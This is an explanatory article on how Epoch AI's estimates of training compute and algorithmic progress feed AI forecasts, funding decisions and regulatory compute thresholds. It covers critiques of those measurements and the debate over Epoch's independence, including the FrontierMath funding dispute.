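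Besiroglu and Erdil expected a much longer wait, putting human-level AI in 2045 or later. In April 2025, the month AI 2027 appeared, they were guests on an episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast called "AGI is still 30 years away". Part of the difference is that the AI 2027 team was predicting a superhuman coder, and coding is only one kind of work. But the team expected such a coder to speed up AI research so much that the other abilities would soon follow. Besiroglu and Erdil doubted this because research needs compute for experiments as well as ideas, and they thought automated researchers would soon run short of compute.

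That argument was about what people or machines can do with a given amount of compute, so Epoch's growth rates could not settle it. Besiroglu defended a date about 16 years later than the median from his own work, a model that Epoch had built on the Direct Approach.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a new model. The *AI Futures Model* (2025) post places GATE in the same tradition as Cotra's report because both start from the compute needed to train human-level AI. GATE also models how automating AI research could make human-level AI arrive sooner. Epoch's data informed the new model more directly than it informed AI 2027's dates. Lifland told Epoch AI that his team used the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate the recent rate of software progress and entered that rate as a parameter.

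Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, uses Epoch's figures to help decide where its money goes. Luke Muehlhauser, who directs its grants on AI governance and policy, said that its AI strategy depends heavily on when advanced AI will arrive. Its updated analysis of that question often took parameter values from Epoch's reports. He did not say which values, or whether different ones would have changed a grant.

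Both statements are testimonials that Epoch collected in a survey and selected for its impact report. Coefficient Giving also has an interest in Epoch as its largest funder. Epoch's *Funders* page lists about $48 million in grants from Coefficient Giving since June 2022, nearly half of which came in October 2026.

### Models above the legal thresholds

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its developer can show otherwise. Since August 2025, developers of such models have had extra duties, including assessing and reducing the risks and reporting serious incidents.

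US rules have used a threshold ten times higher. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, uses the same threshold to define a frontier model.

None of these three texts cites Epoch as the source of its number. Epoch's data is more clearly used to estimate how many models a threshold will cover. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) used Epoch's database to forecast these counts up to 2028. In April 2025, there were about 30 public models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and two above 10<sup>26</sup>.

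| Training compute | Models by end of 2028, median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| Above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 81 | 45 to 148 |

Kumar and Manning began with the total compute the world would use for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assumed that 40% of it would train publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the following two years. They then divided this training compute between large and small models in the same proportions as in Epoch's data for 2017 to 2023.

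Kumar and Manning's growth rate of 4.1 is a weighted average, with a quarter of the weight on the 6.3-fold annual growth they found in Epoch's database and three-quarters on a figure of 3.4 from Dean. They applied 3.4 to all AI computing, but in the forecast Dean published for AI 2027, that figure describes only the leading company, and the world total grows 2.25-fold a year. Using 2.25 instead would reduce the average to about 3.3 and lower the forecast.

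There are also reasons to expect more models than they forecast. Epoch's database misses some less prominent models above a threshold, especially as the threshold falls further behind the frontier, and a company that modifies someone else's model may take on duties of its own. But some models above the threshold will fall outside the law, for example if their developers release them only in China.

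Epoch AI itself projected about 30 notable models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. If the number grew at a steady rate between those dates, it would be a little over 100 at the end of 2028, which is within Kumar and Manning's interval. This agreement is only modest support for either forecast, because both extrapolate from much the same data.

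Both forecasts show the number of covered models growing faster each year. A regulator that wants a steadier number could set the threshold relative to the largest model so far. Kumar and Manning estimated that about 14 to 16 new models a year would come within a factor of ten of the largest.

Epoch's estimates are much less useful for deciding whether a particular model exceeds a compute threshold. Its estimate of GPT-4's training compute is twice the EU threshold, but the 90% range extends far below that level. A regulator would need the developer's own records to settle such a case.

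### Companies and government clients

Company executives also use estimates of algorithmic progress in public arguments. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that better methods were making training about 4 times more efficient each year. Amodei had earlier co-written OpenAI's *AI and Compute*. He also linked to "another estimate" without naming its author. His guess was higher than Ho and colleagues' estimate of 2.8 times a year, but well within their interval.

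DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had trained its V3 model cheaply, and Amodei wanted to show that this was no breakthrough. His conclusion depended on how fast he assumed costs were falling. If they fall fourfold in a year, a company can match a year-old American model for about a quarter of the price. Amodei judged V3 to be worse than those models by about a factor of two in compute, so he reasoned that even an eightfold saving would be on trend. If costs fall 2.8-fold in a year, the on-trend saving is only about 5.6-fold.

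Google DeepMind commissioned *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report in which Epoch projected compute, electricity and data to the end of the decade and found that the likely obstacles to further scaling could be overcome. It also paid Epoch to evaluate the mathematical ability of its Gemini Deep Think model, and xAI commissioned a similar evaluation of Grok 4.

DeepMind researchers also worked with Epoch on "Rosetta Stone", a method for comparing models tested on different benchmarks, which Epoch then used to build the Epoch Capabilities Index. Rohin Shah of DeepMind told Epoch AI that the company applies the method to its unreleased models and that the results support many kinds of decisions. His team was also trying to extend it to forecast dangerous capabilities, though he was not yet sure they would use it. This is the most specific evidence that Epoch's work affects decisions inside an AI company,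 but the method measures capabilities rather than compute.

Epoch carried out 13 commissioned projects and consultations in 2025. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, paid for a report on the power demand of AI training. The investment firms Sequoia Capital and Bridgewater Associates bought research or advice, as did the EU AI Office and the UK's AI Security Institute and Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

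Epoch AI says it prefers projects with public results and insists on editorial independence over anything it can publish. It makes exceptions for some government work on sensitive subjects. In its list of clients, it describes its EU and UK work only as "consultations", so outsiders cannot tell which estimates officials used or whether the estimates affected a decision.

Epoch doesn't recommend policies, but it will also point out their consequences. For example, it says it might estimate how many developers a compute threshold would affect, and note that the threshold would have to rise over time to keep that number small.

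## What are the strongest objections, and how have they been answered?

Critics have questioned two assumptions that forecasters and regulators make when they rely on Epoch's figures: that the figures measure what their names suggest, and that Epoch reports them impartially.

### Is algorithmic progress mismeasured?

The most serious technical criticism concerns the work to which Besiroglu contributed most. The eight-month halving time that he, Ho and their co-authors published implies that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the sources of that gain, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small models for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), changing one component at a time and measuring how much compute each version needed to reach the same error. Most changes gave less than a twofold gain. All the tested changes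 together, including the switch from LSTMs (an older design) to transformers, gave only a 7.9-fold gain. The separate gains multiply to 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlapped. Adding published estimates for innovations the team did not test raises the total to about 76-fold, which is still about 290 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain.

The team attributes most of the missing gain to two changes that help more as compute grows. One is the transformer. The other is the correction that DeepMind's Chinchilla paper made to the balance between model size and training text. In the experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM rose from 7.9-fold at an easy error target to 29-fold at a harder one. A scaling law shows how this can happen. Suppose the error above the floor falls with compute *C* as *C*<sup>−*p*</sup> for LSTMs and as *C*<sup>−*q*</sup> for transformers, with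 *q* larger than *p*. To match a transformer, an LSTM then needs more compute by a factor that grows as

$$C^{\,q/p-1}$$

The advantage therefore increases whenever developers use more compute, even if nobody invents anything. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, a typical amount for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, they attributed a 352-fold gain to the transformer, 3.7-fold to the Chinchilla correction and 2.6-fold to everything else, for a total of about 3,360-fold. They reported a total of 6,930-fold in the abstract they presented at the ICML 2026 conference. The total is sensitive to small changes in the measured slopes.

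In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes illustrates the problem with an example. Suppose transformers are *N* times as efficient as LSTMs at the scale of 2018 and 10*N* times as efficient at the scale of 2025. Developers switch to transformers in 2018 and then only make them larger. Epoch's method would show a further tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency by 2025, or about 39% a year, even though the algorithms had not improved since the switch.

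Suppose compute grew 1,000-fold in the same period. Multiplying the two trends gives a 10,000-fold rise in effective compute, which correctly describes the increase in compute an LSTM would need. But the 2018 transformer would match the 2025 model with only 1,000 times its original compute. A forecaster who puts the 10,000 into a scaling law fitted to transformers therefore counts part of the benefit of scale twice. If compute stopped growing, the forecast would still add 39% a year to effective compute, although the true gain would be zero.

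The research organisation Forethought estimated the size of the effect in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, using an earlier version of the Gundlach results. By its estimate, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 (doubling about every 7 months) when compute grew as it actually did, but only 155-fold (doubling about every 13 months) for a training run fixed at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP.

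Anson Ho replied in February 2026 in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI newsletter that gives his personal views. He accepted much of the criticism and wrote that almost all existing estimates, which include his own, were misleading. But he was not ready to rely on one paper. Its experiments used at most 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, and it extrapolated from them over about five orders of magnitude. Ho also observed that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by methods whose benefits depend on scale.

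He thought better data explained this more easily, and credited the argument to the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Developers used to train on raw web pages, but they now filter their text heavily, generate some of it with other models, and pay experts to write examples of the tasks they want a model to do. Training a small model on a larger one's output can also save a lot of compute. DistilBERT kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of the training compute. Ho and colleagues had counted such gains as algorithmic progress. The classification matters little to a forecaster who needs only the total, but it matters for extrapolation, because progress that depends on buying expert data may not continue at the same rate as progress that depends on new ideas.

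Ho took another criticism even more seriously. Parker Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) pointed out that the original model assumes every laboratory uses the same algorithms in a given year. But a laboratory with better algorithms may choose to train on more data, and the regression then attributes gains from the algorithms to the data. Ho called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal", since the true rate of algorithmic progress could be as much as nine times slower.

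Other measurements show much faster progress. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tracked the least compute any model needed to reach each of a range of benchmark scores between 2023 and 2025. That minimum fell 16-fold a year by the median of his trend lines and about 60-fold by a weighted average. Many of the trend lines are based on only a few models, and one implied a 30,000-fold fall per year. Scher expected a 20-fold fall the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

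| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | Compute to reach a given error on text, before post-training | 2.8-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2012–2023 | Identified innovations, extrapolated to the compute of notable models | 2.1-fold |
| MIRI, 2023–2025 | Least compute to repeat a benchmark score, including some post-training | 16- to 60-fold |
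| Ho's guess in 2026 | All training, including post-training | 10-fold (80% interval 2 to 50) |

Much of the gap between 2.8 and 60 comes from measuring different things. Scher's figure includes gains from reasoning training, which raise benchmark scores sharply. It also reflects the compute needed to repeat an achievement, and a developer doing so can learn from a larger model's output without counting that model's compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, found a similar spread within one dataset of 809 models. Methods shared across the industry made training 7.5 times more efficient in about two years. Over a similar period, the compute that major developers needed to reach one modest score fell 50-fold, or almost 8,000-fold with small developers included.

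Ho's and Gundlach's annual rates are close, but they disagree about whether the gains would continue if compute stopped growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests one reason they might continue. Developers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they were planning such runs, and they would look for other methods if compute were fixed.

Nobody has data that settles this, and a lot depends on it. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, modelled whether AI could keep speeding up its own development without more chips or human researchers. It did in 49% of his simulations. The share was 0% when efficiency progress was in the slowest fifth of the range and 85% when it was in the fastest fifth.

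### Does training compute still track ability?

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks but probably took less compute to train. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to a change in post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. Developers had typically used 100 times more compute on the first stage, pre-training, than on post-training. New reasoning methods then improved post-training so much that a model could reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch's illustration, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could now match the results of $200 million and $2 million. OpenAI could have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more time and experiments, and it was under pressure from competitors.

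Epoch expected the saving to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training compute in eight months, and any further growth would raise total training compute. Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would take more compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's secrecy about its largest models makes this prediction hard to check.

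GPT-5 was part of a wider pattern. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than 3 times its training compute, whereas growth of 5 times a year would have meant about 56 times. The largest training runs kept growing but did not always produce the best models. Epoch's fivefold trend still describes the largest runs well, but it is a poorer guide to the best models than it was before 2024.

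On the other side, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of frontier models' performance to their compute. But their data end in March 2025, when GPT-4.5 was the top model, and GPT-5 overtook it five months later.

Training compute also does not measure what a model gains by working longer on each answer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. OpenAI's total capacity more than quadrupled during 2025, so its inference compute must have grown even faster.

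Epoch has responded by measuring companies as well as models. The explorer estimates all the compute that five leading developers use, based on power capacity, financial filings and data on their sites. Secrecy limits these estimates too. OpenAI is the only one of the five to have disclosed its capacity over time, and Epoch's 90% interval for Google DeepMind runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100 equivalents. Stock-market listings did require the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai to publish their research spending on compute, which Epoch compared with the cost of their final training runs. To measure ability, Epoch relies on its capabilities index, which doesn't use compute figures. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked first on the index in September 2026 with 166 points, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page.

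A company's total compute is less useful than training compute for the original kind of forecast, because the company can use it to run experiments, serve customers or train one very large model, and the total does not show which.

### Is compute a poor guide to risk and social effect?

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She considered the relationship between compute and risk uncertain and fast-changing, because better data, distillation and extra inference can all make a model more capable without adding much to its training compute. She pointed out that small recent models outperform much larger old ones, as when Llama 3 8B beat Falcon 180B. That comparison somewhat overstates her case, because the legal thresholds are set in compute, not parameters.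 Falcon has 22 times as many parameters, but Meta trained Llama on more text, so by the usual formula Falcon took only about 5 times as much compute.

Lennart Heim, one of Epoch's founders, and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They treat a threshold as a first filter that picks out models for further evaluation, and what the developer must do then depends on the results. A developer can calculate a model's compute before training it, and regulators can check the figure more easily than they can test for danger.

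Developments since 2024 support parts of both arguments. If the compute needed for a given ability falls 16-fold a year, an ability that first took 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP will take 10<sup>25</sup> about ten months later. If it falls 2.8-fold a year, the same drop will take a little over two years. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, was only six to seven months behind the best closed models on cybersecurity tasks. As Hooker warned, a fixed threshold cannot stop dangerous abilities from spreading to models below it.

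A filter can still catch such abilities where they first appear if it is set low enough. If Epoch's rough estimate for GPT-4 is right, most of the best models up to September 2025 used less than 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> would have caught those at or above GPT-4's level, while the US threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> would have missed nearly all of them. The Gundlach findings also support the defenders' case. Forethought reasons that if most efficiency gains need large training runs, a cap on the size of runs would hold back progress for longer than the usual estimates imply.

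Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a broader objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that a technology affects society only as people and organisations adopt it, which can take decades. Factories gained little from electricity until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work. On this view, even perfect measurements of compute would be little help to Epoch in predicting when AI will transform the economy.

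By late 2026 the evidence was mixed. OpenAI's products had around one billion users, which is very fast adoption compared with electricity, but use does not necessarily mean replacing workers. Models had become better at hacking, yet in October Epoch AI found that US adults were no more likely to face cyber incidents than in June, when Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model. Four months is a short period, though, and a survey of ordinary incidents is weak evidence about rare disasters. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weakest inside the AI companies, which can adopt their own tools without waiting for anyone else. Epoch AI found that contributors to OpenAI's Codex software merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days, up from about 2% a year earlier.

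### Is Epoch independent?

Doubts about Epoch's independence began with FrontierMath, its benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, compared with less than 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed only then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, Fortune (2025) reported. A contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that the mathematicians who wrote the problems, more than 60 according to The Decoder, had not known about the funding.

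Besiroglu answered in the comments on that post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. He wrote that Epoch's contract had barred it from naming OpenAI until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch had made a mistake in not negotiating harder for permission to tell contributors. He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, a later statement that he and Sevilla signed, conceded more. The contract had always allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, as long as it didn't name the company. OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and had access to all their solutions except 50, which Epoch would withhold for independent tests. Epoch was still preparing those 50 problems in January 2025, so it could not have used them to check o3's December score. When Epoch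 tested the public version of o3 that April, it reported a score of about 10% and noted that OpenAI might have used a different version with more computing power. Epoch's willingness to publish a score less than half of its funder's is some evidence of editorial independence.

FrontierMath also had errors unrelated to its funding. In June 2026 Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* that 42% of the problems had contained errors. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Errors in the answer key can cause correct solutions from any company's model to be marked wrong, whereas early access to the solutions could help only OpenAI's models. Better checking fixes the errors, but only disclosing the funding and withholding solutions from OpenAI address the conflict of interest. Neither problem affects Epoch's compute trends, which it calculates mainly from model sizes, training data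 and chips.

The founding of Mechanize in April 2025 also raised doubts about the purpose of Epoch's research and who would benefit from it. TechCrunch reported that Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, saw the company as near-confirmation that the research had been feeding into work on more capable AI. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, respected the founders' earlier work but thought that automating most jobs would be a huge loss for most people. Neither man had identified an error in the data. People who expect to profit from automation might be tempted to exaggerate how soon it will come, but Besiroglu and Erdil were then publicly arguing for later dates than many other forecasters.

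Epoch AI now discloses much more. Its funding page lists its larger paid projects, including a 2026 audit of FrontierMath's data that OpenAI paid for. Epoch acknowledges there that many of its projects may help advance AI, and promises to disclose sponsorship and data-access agreements with industry. It also says, without giving amounts, that it invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, so it has a financial interest in the industry it measures.

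Epoch publishes the database behind its main estimates, so readers can check them. Scher used Epoch's compute figures to argue that progress was much faster than Epoch had reported, and Gundlach and colleagues used its compute trend to argue that much of the progress depended on scale. The Gundlach study received funding from Open Philanthropy, Epoch's largest donor, and its co-author Neil Thompson also co-wrote the 2024 paper it criticises.
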